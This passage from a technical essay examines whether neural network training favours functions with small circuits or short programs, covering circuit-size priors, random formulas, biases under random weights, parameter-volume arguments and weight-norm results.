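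The proof of the nearly linear gain with a time limit uses parity. For any *m* examples, some circuit with a number of gates proportional to *m* fits them all, because a decision tree can separate them by testing one bit at a time. If *m* is much smaller than *n*, the shortest circuit that fits is too small to read every input bit. Flipping a bit that the circuit doesn't read changes the parity but not the circuit's output, so the circuit is right exactly half the time on uniformly random strings.

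The upper bound comes from Pippenger and Fischer's construction, which turns a program that runs for about *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps into a circuit larger by a factor of about *n*<sup>*c*</sup> log *n*. The gate addresses add another factor of log *n*. Pinon and colleagues note that a different definition of the time-limited universal machine would remove one of the two log *n* factors. For 1,000-bit strings and programs that take quadratic time, the lower bound is just under 1,000 and the upper bound is about 100 million, ignoring constants.

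Whether the gain grows faster than *n* is an open question. If it never does, P ≠ NP. A proof that the provable gain grows faster, by at least a small power of *n*, would show that some problem in P needs circuits of more than linear size. Most theorists expect such problems to exist. But according to Carmosino and colleagues, as of 2025 the best lower bound for any specific function in NP was about 5*n* gates, and nobody had ruled out that every problem in NP has linear-size circuits. Pinon and colleagues show that the gain grows faster than *n* if some problem solvable in time 2<sup>*O*(*n*)</sup> needs exponentially large circuits.

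The theorems also apply to neural networks in which every connection has its own weight, because translating between Boolean circuits and these networks changes the description length by at most a constant factor. Pinon and colleagues leave convolutional and recurrent networks, which reuse weights, to later work. They also ignore the computation needed to find the shortest description, so their results concern an ideal learner. Whether training a network produces a similar bias is a separate question.

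### Why the choice of language matters more for circuits

Changing the universal machine changes a function's Kolmogorov complexity by at most an additive constant. A program for one machine also runs on another if an interpreter precedes it, and the interpreter has the same length for every program. A constant of 100,000 bits can still outweigh the differences between short programs, but it stays the same however complex the function is.

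This guarantee weakens as a complexity measure gives more weight to running time. Allender and colleagues find that changing the universal machine adds a constant to plain complexity and a logarithmic term to Levin's Kt. The change can multiply KT by a constant and a logarithmic factor, because one machine may take longer than another to do the same work.

Changing the gate set can multiply the size of a circuit. An XOR gate outputs the parity of two bits, so 100 XOR gates can compute the parity of 101 bits. With AND, OR and NOT gates, the standard construction replaces each XOR gate with four gates, so the total is 400. Schnorr proved that the minimum is exactly 300 if NOT gates aren't counted, a result that Carmosino and colleagues build on. Fixing one input bit makes at least three of the AND and OR gates unnecessary, and the remaining circuit computes the parity of the other bits or its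 opposite. Repeating this step until one bit is left gives a lower bound of 3(*n* − 1) gates for *n* bits.

A larger factor on one function can change how it compares with others. The AND of 101 bits takes 100 gates in either gate set. The next table gives rough description lengths, with addresses long enough to identify any input or gate:

| Function | With XOR gates | Without XOR gates |
|---|---|---|
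| AND of 101 bits | 1,800 bits | 1,800 bits |
| Parity of 101 bits | 1,800 bits | 8,000 bits |
| AND of 1,001 bits | 24,000 bits | 24,000 bits |
| Parity of 1,001 bits | 24,000 bits | 112,000 bits |

If circuits can use XOR gates, AND and parity are equally likely under a length-based prior. Without those gates, parity takes an extra 6,200 bits to describe at 101 inputs and an extra 88,000 at 1,001. For programs, by contrast, adding a special instruction for parity saves at most about the length of the parity program, roughly 100 bits for inputs of any length.

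In a neural network, the arithmetic operations and activation functions serve as the gates. Translating a network into a Boolean circuit can increase its size by a large constant factor, since a single bfloat16 multiply-add takes about 2,000 Boolean gates. An unusual activation function can also let a network compute a particular function with far fewer operations. For example, a single neuron can compute the parity of its binary inputs by adding them to get *k* and then taking cos(π*k*), which is 1 when *k* is even and −1 when *k* is odd. A claim that networks are biased toward functions with small circuits is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the architecture.

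### Weight sharing as a form of code reuse

A transformer's weights describe its computation in far fewer bits than a list of gates would. The circuit for an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B with a full context window has about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> gates. Listing them at 112 bits each would take more than 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> bits, about 50 million times the 64 billion bits in the weights. The architecture supplies the rest of the description by fixing the layout of every multiplier, which accounts for a factor of more than 6,000, and by applying the same weights at all 8,192 positions.

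Reusing weights across positions works like a loop whose repetitions run in parallel. If a layer learns a rule for combining two neighbouring tokens, it can apply that rule throughout the text without storing it again. The next layer has its own weights, however, so a rule that the network needs at several depths requires several copies. The number of stored copies depends on where the repetitions take place:

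| Where the network applies a rule 1,000 times | Copies in the weights |
|---|---|
| At 1,000 positions in one layer | 1 |
| In 1,000 successive layers | 1,000 |
| In 1,000 repetitions of a looped block | 1 |
| In 1,000 successive passes, through written tokens | 1 |

In the parity tournament for 1,024 bits, a circuit contains 1,023 copies of the two-bit block. A transformer that performs one round per layer needs only ten, because all the blocks in a round can share weights. A program or a looped model needs one. With this method, the number of copies therefore grows with log *n* for the transformer and with *n* for the circuit, so the results of Pinon and colleagues for plain networks don't apply directly to transformers.

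Questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", can test whether trained networks store facts twice. In a single pass, the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first, so a fact that can serve as either step may need two copies. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured the question-answering capacity of transformers of different sizes. The results were consistent with the networks learning each fact twice when they answered directly but only once when they used a chain of thought. However, Johnston and colleagues found no evidence of the two copies when they trained probes on the networks' internal values to look for them.

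Duplicate storage also can't fully explain failures on such questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that forced a model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, but the model still couldn't combine two made-up facts in a single pass. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt contained all the facts: three birth years and three statements, each linking two people born in the same year. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. These models didn't have to retrieve the facts from their weights, so at least part of their difficulty must come from chaining the two steps. Other models can do better, as Gemini 3 Pro did on Greenblatt's two-step questions.

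The clearest evidence that reuse across layers matters comes from the nested arithmetic experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The looped networks did far better than an ordinary network of the same depth. They had to learn the procedure only once, while the ordinary network had to learn a version of it in each group of layers that used it.

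## Which functions a length-based prior over circuits favours

A function of two bits has four possible inputs, so there are just 16 of these functions, and we can work out the smallest circuit for each. For the table below, we build the circuits from AND, OR and NOT gates and give a function that needs *g* gates a weight of 2<sup>−*g*</sup>. We then divide each weight by the total, 6.125, to get a probability.

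| Gates | Functions | Weight of each | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *x*; *y* | 1 | 16.3% |
| 1 | NOT *x*; NOT *y*; *x* AND *y*; *x* OR *y* | 1/2 | 8.2% |
| 2 | always 0; always 1; the negations of AND and OR; AND and OR with one input negated | 1/4 | 4.1% |
| 4 | XOR and its negation | 1/16 | 1.0% |

A uniform prior would give each of the 16 two-input Boolean functions a probability of 6.25%. Under the length-based prior, copying an input is 16 times as likely as XOR, though the ranking depends on the gate set.

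### Most functions need large circuits

Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that functions with small circuits are rare. In a circuit with *s* gates and *n* inputs, each gate has one of three types and takes its inputs from at most *n* + *s* places. The number of functions whose smallest circuit has *s* gates is therefore at most

$$\frac{s}{s!}\left(3(n+s)^2\right)^s$$

The factor *s* allows any gate to be the output. The formula divides by *s*! because renumbering the gates doesn't change the circuit. There are 2<sup>256</sup> functions of eight bits, and by this formula fewer than 2% of them have a circuit of 29 gates or fewer. Most functions of *n* bits need about 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* gates. That is 32 gates for eight bits and about 52,000 for 20 bits, though the parity of 20 bits needs only 76.

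If each gate added only one bit to a circuit's length, complex functions would get most of the prior's weight because they outnumber the simple ones. A circuit can compute any function of eight bits by using one bit to choose between two functions of the other seven, and so on down to functions of two bits. This takes at most 209 gates, so each of the 2<sup>256</sup> functions would have a weight of at least 2<sup>-209</sup>, for a total of at least 2<sup>47</sup>. Functions that need five gates or fewer would get less than 1% of that total.

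A complete description of a circuit also has to name each gate's inputs, which makes any particular large circuit much less likely. Suppose a prior gives probability 2<sup>−(*s*+1)</sup> to circuits with *s* gates, with each gate's type and inputs chosen at random. Half the probability goes to circuits with no gates, which copy one of the eight inputs. At most 2<sup>−30</sup>, about one in a billion, goes to functions that need 30 gates or more, though these make up over 98% of all functions. A shorter code for the number of gates, using about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits, would raise this upper limit to about 3%.

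### Random formulas

Under a length-based prior, a function's probability is the total probability of all the circuits that compute it, not only the smallest. Theorists have studied random circuits mostly in the case of formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to at most one other gate. A formula is a tree whose leaves are variables or negated variables and whose other nodes are AND or OR gates. The complexity *L*(*f*) of a function *f* is the number of leaves in its smallest formula.

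*And/or tree probabilities of Boolean functions* (Gardy and Woods, 2005) describes a way to grow a random formula from the root. Each node becomes a leaf with probability 1/2, and otherwise becomes a gate with two nodes below it. The gate types and the variables, of which there are *n*, are then drawn at random. A particular formula with *m* leaves has probability 4/(16*n*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so this is a length-based prior in which each additional leaf adds log<sub>2</sub>(16*n*) bits to the formula's code length.

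Another method gives equal probability to all formulas with *m* leaves and then lets *m* grow without limit. Gardy (2006), in *Random Boolean expressions*, gives the probabilities for two variables under both methods:

| Function | Weight 2<sup>−gates</sup> | Coin-flip formulas | Very large formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 16.3% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Always 1 | 4.1% | 8.6% | 20.9% |
| *x* AND *y* | 8.2% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
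| XOR | 1.0% | 0.06% | 0.23% |

Constant functions are relatively common among very large formulas, which have more chances to contain something like *x* OR NOT *x*. With three variables, the probability that a very large formula computes the parity of all three is about one in 12 million, compared with one in 256 if each of the 256 functions were equally likely.

Random draws also favour functions that many different formulas compute. The functions *x* AND *y* AND *z* and *x* AND (*y* OR *z*) both need three leaves, so a prior based only on minimal size would treat them alike. But Gardy and Woods count 12 smallest formulas for the first and four for the second, and with three variables the coin-flip probabilities are 0.28% and 0.08%.

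For very large formulas, Kozik (2008), in *Subcritical pattern languages for and/or trees*, proved that the probability of a fixed function depends on its complexity and on the number *n* of available variables:

$$P_n(f) \approx \frac{B_f}{n^{L(f)+1}}$$

Here *B<sub>f</sub>* is a constant for each function. When *n* is large, doubling it divides the probability of *x* AND *y* by about 8 and that of XOR, which needs four leaves, by about 32. Each leaf of the smallest formula must have the right variable out of *n*, which is equivalent to a penalty of log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits per leaf. The extra 1 in the exponent comes from the rest of the formula. *Associative and commutative tree representations for Boolean functions* (2013) explains that a typical large formula for a fixed function is a smallest formula expanded once. For example, *x* OR (*x* AND anything) equals *x*, so adding one more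 *x* allows the formula to include an arbitrarily large part that doesn't affect its value.

Lefmann and Savický had earlier proved bounds for every function, including very complex ones. With a later improvement, Genitrini, Gittenberger and Mailler, in *No Shannon effect induced by And/Or trees*, state them as

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{8n}\right)^{L(f)+1} \le P_n(f) \le \left(1 + O(1/n)\right)e^{-c\,(L(f)+1)/n^2}$$

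where *c* is a constant. The gap between these bounds is wide, and the upper one has little effect until the complexity is well above *n*<sup>2</sup>.

Kozik's theorem concerns one function at a time, so it doesn't show which functions get most of the probability. At most about *n*<sup>*L*</sup> functions have complexity *L*, and each gets about 1/*n*<sup>*L*+1</sup>, so each level of complexity gets at most about 1/*n* in total. Genitrini and colleagues conclude that all functions up to any fixed complexity together get a share that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. They also prove that functions with complexity up to slightly more than *n*<sup>2</sup> together always get at least a fixed positive share. Their proof guarantees only about 0.1%, but they didn't try to find the best value.

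Genitrini and Gittenberger (2010), in *No Shannon effect on probability distributions on Boolean functions*, obtained a higher figure for formulas built from "if *x* then *y*". For large *n*, functions with complexity up to 9π*n*<sup>2</sup>/16 get at least 9/64 (14%) of the probability. With 20 variables, this limit would be about 700 leaves, whereas most functions need around 240,000. The "Shannon effect" in both titles means that nearly all the probability falls on functions of almost maximal complexity. The two proofs rule this out, but they don't show that simple functions get most of the probability.

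The result for coin-flip formulas is much stronger. Genitrini and Gittenberger prove that as the number of variables grows, nearly all the probability goes to read-once functions, which can be written as a formula where each variable appears only once. With AND and OR gates, the AND of three bits is read-once but parity isn't. This is partly an effect of having many variables. Half of all coin-flip formulas are a single leaf, and other short formulas rarely repeat a variable when there are many to draw from.

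All these results depend on how the formulas are drawn. In *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions*, Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues (2014) measured size by all the nodes of a tree instead of its leaves. They found a similar power law, but constant functions kept a fixed share of the probability as *n* grew, whereas their share shrinks to zero under the usual measure. *And/or trees* (2015) reports a very different distribution when the tree shapes come from random binary search trees. According to *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas*, Savický found broad conditions under which formulas of growing depth approach a uniform distribution over all functions. In *Balanced And/Or trees and linear threshold functions*, Fournier, Gardy and Genitrini prove that balanced random formulas of AND and OR gates instead approach functions that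 compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a fixed value.

### Random weights

A perceptron, the simplest neural network, computes exactly this kind of function. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied a perceptron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its input bits is above zero. They drew the weights at random from a distribution in which flipping the sign of any weight makes no difference. If *T* is the number of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1, they proved that

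$$P(T = t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \ldots, 2^n - 1$$

An example with weights of size 1, 2 and 4 shows why. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so the sign of the sum depends only on the largest weight whose input bit is 1. The 4 determines the sign for four of the eight inputs, the 2 for two and the 1 for one. *T* is therefore the sum of the positive weights, which is 5 for the weights +1, −2 and +4. The eight sign patterns are equally likely and give each value of *T* from 0 to 7 exactly once. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that sign patterns and values of *T* also match one-to-one for almost any other weight sizes.

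For seven bits, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, compared with 1/2<sup>128</sup> if all functions were equally likely. The perceptron can compute only seven functions that output 1 for exactly one input. Together these also have a probability of 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. For each number of ones near 64, the perceptron can compute far more functions, and these share the same total of 1/128.

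A function of *n* bits with few ones or few zeros is simple because a formula can list the exceptions, using fewer than 2*n* gates for each exception. A seven-bit function with at most one exception therefore needs fewer than 14 gates. A random perceptron computes such a function about 2% of the time, even though, by Shannon's count, fewer than one in ten million seven-bit functions have circuits that small.

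The number of ones in a function's truth table is only a rough guide to its simplicity. A function that copies one input is simple, but it has as many ones as zeros. Among the seven-bit functions with 64 ones, the most probable were the seven that copy an input, so random weights favour simplicity in other ways too. Parity also has 64 ones and a circuit of only 24 gates, but its probability is zero because a perceptron can't compute it.

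A single hidden layer of 64 neurons can compute every function of seven bits. Adding more layers makes complex functions less likely. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks with ReLU activations, each extra layer strengthens the bias towards functions with very unequal numbers of ones and zeros. In very deep networks, the two constant functions get nearly all the probability.

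The size of the random weights can also matter. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), drew random weights 100 million times for ten-layer networks with seven input bits and a different activation function, tanh. They measured a function's complexity by how well its list of outputs compresses. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, a function's probability fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so all levels of complexity were roughly equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, each of the simplest functions was still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. But complex functions dominated because there are so many more of them, as they would under a prior that counts each gate as only one bit.

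### What small circuits can and can't do cheaply

A size prior penalizes long computations because each step usually needs its own gates. For functions of 1,024-bit strings, it favours an arbitrary lookup table that depends on only eight particular bits over the parity of the whole string, because the table needs at most 209 gates and parity needs 4,092. The universal prior favours parity, which has the shorter program. Parity's Turing machine takes 108 bits in the encoding of Pinon and colleagues, while a typical table needs about 256 bits in any language, one for each combination of the eight input bits.

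The same preference applies to short lists of exceptions. Recognising one particular string of 1,024 bits takes at most 1,024 gates. AND gates check the bits that should be 1, OR gates check the bits that should be 0, and a NOT gate and a final AND gate combine the results. A circuit that outputs 1 for three memorised strings and 0 for all others takes at most 3,074 gates, fewer than parity needs. With four strings, this method takes 4,099 gates, slightly more than parity. A program that stores three typical strings would need about 3,072 bits, almost 30 times as many as a program for parity.

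A length-based prior over circuits also favours functions whose parts can share intermediate results. A formula for the XOR of *a* and *b*, such as (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (NOT *a* AND *b*), contains *a* and *b* twice each. If *a* and *b* are the parities of the two halves of a bit string, the formula has to compute each parity twice. Doubling the number of bits therefore quadruples the number of leaves, so two bits need 4 leaves, eight bits need 64, and 1,024 bits need about a million. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that no such formula can have fewer leaves at these lengths. A circuit computes each parity once and uses the result twice, so doubling the number of bits only about doubles its size.

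A circuit can reuse a result only when the inputs are the same, so a rule applied to different inputs needs a separate copy for each.

Long computations don't always get low probability under a size prior, because some have a shortcut that uses few gates, and others may have one that nobody has found. Estimates of how strongly the prior penalizes a slow method are therefore usually based on the smallest known circuit.

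### What a limit on depth changes

A size prior does not take depth into account. A circuit can compute the parity of 1,024 bits with 1,023 two-bit XOR blocks, arranged either in a chain or in a balanced tree. Both circuits have 4,092 gates and therefore the same prior weight, but the chain has a depth of 3,069 and the tree a depth of 30.

If the prior excludes circuits deeper than 32 gates and rescales the remaining probabilities, the chain gets zero and the tournament stays. Parity loses little, since one of its smallest circuits is already shallow. For other functions, the shallow circuits are larger. The next table compares three standard ways to add two 64-bit numbers:

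| Method | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Carry from one column to the next, as in school | about 570 | 130 |
| Brent–Kung adder, which combines carries in a tree | about 800 | 26 |
| Kogge–Stone adder, which does more of this work in parallel | about 1,400 | 18 |

Without a depth limit, the school method is the most likely of the three adders. At 22 bits per gate, the roughly 230 extra gates of the Brent–Kung adder make it less likely by a factor of about 2<sup>5,000</sup>. A depth limit of 32 excludes the school method and makes the Brent–Kung adder the most likely. A limit of 20 leaves only the Kogge–Stone adder. All three compute the same function, so the limit changes which method of addition is most likely. It also makes addition less likely relative to functions that already have small, shallow circuits.

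A very tight limit on depth can reverse the ranking of functions by circuit size. Parity has one of the smaller circuits at moderate depth, but it has the largest when the formula must be a single OR over ANDs of variables and negated variables. *Average case complexity of DNFs and Shannon semi-effect for narrow subclasses* (2015) gives the number of ANDs parity needs in this format as 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is 32,768 for 16 bits. A circuit that finds the parity of each of four groups of four bits and then combines the results needs only 65 gates at a depth of 6. The tournament, which combines bits in pairs, needs 60 gates at a depth of 12.

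In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) studied a simplified network in which each architecture corresponds to one shape of OR-of-ANDs formula. With random weights, the probability that the network computed a given function fell exponentially with the length of the function's shortest OR-of-ANDs formula.

A depth limit most reduces the prior probability of functions with no known parallel method. For example, a circuit that squares a number of a few hundred digits 1,000 times in a row needs a large but manageable number of gates if its depth is unlimited. If the depth allows only a few dozen squarings in a row, the only known circuits are essentially lookup tables of astronomical size, so the function has practically no probability. A learner with this prior would instead favour functions that match the repeated squarings on its training examples and have smaller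 circuits within the depth limit, even if they are wrong on other inputs.

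## Whether training a fixed-size network acts like a preference for short circuits or programs

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a critic made the broadest version of the fixed-size objection, arguing that Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors all fail to apply to neural networks. The critic reasoned that every parameter setting has the same size and running time, so these priors cannot rank one setting above another.

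A defender of these priors replied that it is trivial to restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size. The critic asked for an example of a version of Solomonoff induction in which all programs have the same length, or of a circuit prior in which all circuits have the same size.

### How unused bits create a length preference

Such a version is possible because descriptions of equal length can differ in how many of their bits matter. Suppose a network's parameters take up *T* bits, and the network computes a certain function whenever *k* particular bits have the right values. The other *T* − *k* bits can take any values, so 2<sup>*T* − *k*</sup> of the 2<sup>*T*</sup> settings, or a fraction 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, compute the function.

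If a network has 100 bits of parameters and computes a certain function exactly when 20 of those bits have particular values, then choosing all the bits uniformly at random gives that function a probability of 2^-20. A 20-bit program has the same probability under a length-based prior. However, every setting of the network's parameters has 100 bits and takes the same time to run.

Training has this preference only if the remaining bits have no effect on the function and training reaches functions roughly in proportion to the number of settings that compute them.

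### Programs of one fixed length

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) works out an example of the kind the critic wanted. Every program is stored as a string of *T* bits, and all strings start out equally likely. A short program can stop reading before the end of its string, and the unread bits can take any value. Simple programs are therefore encoded by exponentially more strings, which makes them more likely at the start without any explicit reward for being short.

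The learner receives inputs one at a time and predicts a label of 0 or 1 for each. It runs every program on the input, treats each output as a probability for the label 1, and takes a weighted average. After seeing the correct label, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted it well. Its error on an example is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of one bit.

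Bushnaq then limits time and memory. The machine halts after *t* steps, or when a program tries to use more than *s* cells of working tape. For any program μ that runs within these limits, the expected errors satisfy

$$\text{total error of the learner} \le \text{total error of } \mu + C(\mu)$$

where *C*(μ) is the length of the shortest version of μ on that machine. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the labels well, the learner does at most 1,000 bits worse in total, however many examples it sees.

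Changing to another universal machine adds the length of an interpreter to this bound, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. Here the change also increases memory by a constant factor and time from *t* to about *t* log *t*. A network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to run for the extra time.

### From programs to parameter volume

The same derivation works for a network if the learner averages over parameter settings instead of programs. Bushnaq starts with a uniform prior over a box of real-valued parameters and picks any reference setting *w*. Some other settings give nearly the same outputs as *w*, with log-probabilities that differ by at most ε on every possible input. The description length of *w* is then

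$$C(w,\varepsilon) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{volume of the matching settings}}{\text{volume of the whole box}}$$

The tolerance ε is included because specifying a real number exactly could take infinitely many bits. Over *N* examples, the learner's total error is at most that of *w*, plus *C*(*w*, ε), plus *N*ε. If the matching settings fill one part in 2<sup>1,000</sup> of the box and ε is 0.001, the learner's total error over 100,000 examples exceeds that of *w* by at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per example.

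This bound doesn't assume that all the inputs come from the same source, so it still holds if a learner trains on pictures of animals outdoors and then classifies pictures of animals indoors. But it limits only the total, so most of the 1,100 bits could fall just after the switch. It also applies to a learner that averages over all settings and keeps updating, whereas a deployed network uses a single setting that no longer changes.

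Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics applied to neural networks, uses a similar volume, but one that includes all settings that give a good match on average over the training distribution. For small ε, the description length grows as −λ log<sub>2</sub> ε, where λ is the learning coefficient, so each halving of ε adds λ bits. Researchers estimate λ by sampling settings near a trained network. Bushnaq leaves open whether the stricter volume behaves the same way and whether sampling can estimate it.

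How closely a uniform prior over parameters resembles a uniform prior over programs depends on whether two conjectures are true. The first is that a learner using programs can do about as well as any network, apart from a one-time penalty for describing the architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a universal machine with enough time can simulate any network to a chosen precision.

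The converse is that a learner using networks can do about as well as any program within the limits, apart from a one-time penalty for describing the universal machine. Bushnaq thinks this is false for architectures in general. The derivation defines an architecture broadly enough to include a family of polynomials, and a random polynomial is unlikely to behave much like a random program.

The converse might still hold for architectures that can simulate a time-limited universal machine, such as recurrent networks and transformers with a chain of thought. Bushnaq tried and failed to prove it for the transformers. The difficulty was keeping unused parameters from interfering with the computation, whatever their values, and each attempt multiplied the program's length by a factor above 1. Such a factor weakens the result more than an added constant would, because its effect grows with the program's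 length. With a factor of 2, a program 10 bits longer than another would be about a million times less likely, compared with 1,024 times less likely under the universal prior.

### Wide networks that copy narrow ones

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower limit on the volume of simple functions in ordinary feedforward networks. The paper considers a wide network whose parameters each take one of *Q* values, including zero. Settings are drawn uniformly at random until one gives the right answer on every training example. If a much narrower network of the same depth computes the correct labels, the theorem gives a minimum probability that a random wide network computes the same function.

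It does so whenever some of its neurons copy the narrow network and the others have no influence. In a plain network, the weights from the unneeded neurons into the copied ones must be zero, but the unneeded neurons' own incoming weights can have any value. Counting the parameters that this fixes gives a lower bound on *p̃*, the probability that a random setting computes the right function. The number of training examples that guarantees an error below ε with probability 1 − δ is then about

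$$N = \frac{-\ln \tilde{p} + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

This is because a random search would find an exact copy after about 1/*p̃* draws, so it tries only about that many candidates, all drawn independently of the training data. With enough examples, a bad candidate among so few is unlikely to fit by luck.

As an illustration, take a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, one output and eight-bit parameters. Suppose a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons computes the labels. For 90% accuracy with 99% probability, the formulas give:

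| What has to be fixed | Parameters | Bits | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every parameter of the plain wide network | 1,103,001 | 8.8 million | 61 million |
| A copy inside the plain wide network | 12,021 | 96,000 | 670,000 |
| A copy inside a wide network with scaling factors | 5,112 | 41,000 | 280,000 |
| The narrow network alone | 1,131 | 9,000 | 63,000 |

In the plain network, 10,890 of the 12,021 fixed parameters only block input from unneeded neurons. Bushnaq ran into the same difficulty. Here too it multiplies the number of parameters that must be fixed, because each copied neuron in the second layer has to block input from 990 others. Doubling the narrow network's hidden layers to 20 neurons adds 1,330 parameters to that network and 11,020 fixed parameters to its copy.

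Scaling factors, which are common in practice, largely solve the problem. They multiply each neuron's input by one adjustable number, so setting that factor and the bias to zero silences the neuron and leaves all its weights free. In this example, silencing fixes about 4,000 parameters, whatever the narrow network computes. Doubling the narrow layers now adds only 1,310 fixed parameters, close to the narrow network's own increase.

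Buzaglo and colleagues also prove that, with enough training examples, usually only a very small share of the settings that fit them all do badly on new inputs. This result solidly supports the mechanism of unused bits for at least one family of networks. Volume can also be calculated exactly for a single perceptron, where Mingard and colleagues found the bias towards functions with very unequal numbers of ones and zeros.

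The theorem favours a small network of the same depth, which is close to a small circuit. Unlike a program, a narrow network needs a separate copy of a rule for every layer that applies it, and each copy reduces the guaranteed volume. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore treat narrow networks as related, but not equivalent, to short programs.

### Small weights and small circuits

Training usually also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Whether this amounts to a preference for short descriptions depends on which functions a network can compute when its weights have a small norm, which measures their overall size.

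Jacot connects a norm of this kind to circuit size in residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Since these networks work with real numbers, the comparison is with the smallest circuit that approximates a function to within an error ε. In a simplified form, the measure of a network's weights θ is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \cdot \left\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i}\right\|$$

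Each weight counts in proportion to its size and to how strongly the output responds to it. The proof uses a more complicated version, but it is also a weighted sum of the sizes of the weights.

To turn a network into a circuit, the proof removes most of the connections. A heuristic version of the argument deletes weights at random, keeping influential ones more often, and scales up the remaining weights to compensate. Errors from separate deletions partly cancel, so about *R*<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> connections are enough, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If *R* is 10 and ε is 0.01, about a million connections remain, whether the network started with ten million or a trillion.

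In the other direction, the proof represents true and false as 1 and −1, and replaces AND with the smaller of two values, OR with the larger, and NOT with a change of sign. Each operation takes a few neurons. None of them enlarges small errors in intermediate values, so *R* grows only roughly in proportion to the number of gates. For inputs between the values the circuit can represent, the network evaluates the circuit at nearby grid points and takes a weighted average of the results.

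Translating a circuit into a network and back can therefore square its size. A circuit of 1,000 gates gives an *R* of the order of 1,000, and pruning a network with that *R* may leave a million connections. Minimising *R* guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest circuit's size. Jacot suspects this gap is narrower for functions whose intermediate steps vary smoothly.

The proof also charges for depth. It measures a circuit with *n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub>, ... gates in successive layers by

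$$\left(n_1^{2/3} + n_2^{2/3} + \cdots\right)^{3/2}$$

This is about 3,200 for 1,000 gates in ten layers of 100, and about 32,000 for the same number of gates in a single chain. Jacot thinks this increase with depth is probably a by-product of the proof. The norm also depends on smoothness, which has little to do with circuit size. For example, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold has a tiny circuit but isn't smooth.

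One result in the paper concerns functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. For these functions, a weighted average of functions with small circuits also has a fairly small circuit, even if the average includes a great many of them. A circuit can estimate the average from a random sample, using rough approximations for most of the sample and accurate ones for a few. This makes minimising circuit size approximately convex. Convex problems have no poor local solutions where a search can get stuck, so this may explain why gradual training succeeds where a search over circuits would fail. However, the result shows convexity in the space of functions, not in the space of weights that training moves through.

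### Small weights and short programs

The result changes if the network can loop. Musat studies transformers that apply one block of layers repeatedly, with a fixed number of bits per weight and a context that gains a blank position at each step. These networks can simulate any Turing machine. For a function *f* with Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the smallest weight norm of a network that computes it satisfies

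$$\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

as *K* grows. Here δ is the smallest non-zero size a weight can have, and ‖θ‖<sub>*p*</sub><sup>*p*</sup> is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power *p*. If all the non-zero weights have size δ, the left-hand side is simply how many there are.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. It removes every neuron with no incoming connections, then lists each non-zero weight and the neurons it connects. If there are *m* non-zero weights, identifying a neuron takes about log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits, so the program is about *m* log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits long. Each weight's value takes only a few bits, so nearly all of the program's bits specify which connections exist.

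The other half stores a program in the pattern of connections. Musat takes a large, mostly zero square matrix of weights and chooses which entries are non-zero to encode the program's bits. As the network loops, it uses a row counter and a column counter to read the matrix entry by entry and copies the program into its context. A fixed set of other weights then acts as a universal machine and runs the program.

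The construction approaches the limit slowly. For a program of a million bits, *K*/log<sub>2</sub> *K* is about 50,000, but the matrix in this construction has about 375,000 non-zero entries. At a trillion bits, it has about twice as many non-zero entries as the formula gives. The theorem also allows errors that grow more slowly than the main term, so, unlike a length-based prior, it can't rank two functions whose complexities differ by 1%.

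Running time has no effect on this norm. A looped network that repeats a rule a million times needs hardly more weights than one that applies it once. Musat shows that, in the limit of very complex tasks and with the right amount of weight decay, the best possible weights compress the training data almost as well as the best choice under the universal prior. A third case, at the opposite extreme, is two-layer networks with weights of −1, 0 and 1. Musat reports that Mingard and colleagues proved in 2025 that neural complexity in these networks matches the length of the shortest formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs.

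| Network | What small weights favour | Cost of repeating a step |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, weights −1, 0 and 1 | short OR-of-ANDs formulas | no room for repeated steps |
| Residual network without loops | small circuits, to within a square | new weights for each repetition |
| Looped transformer with growing context | short programs | almost nothing |

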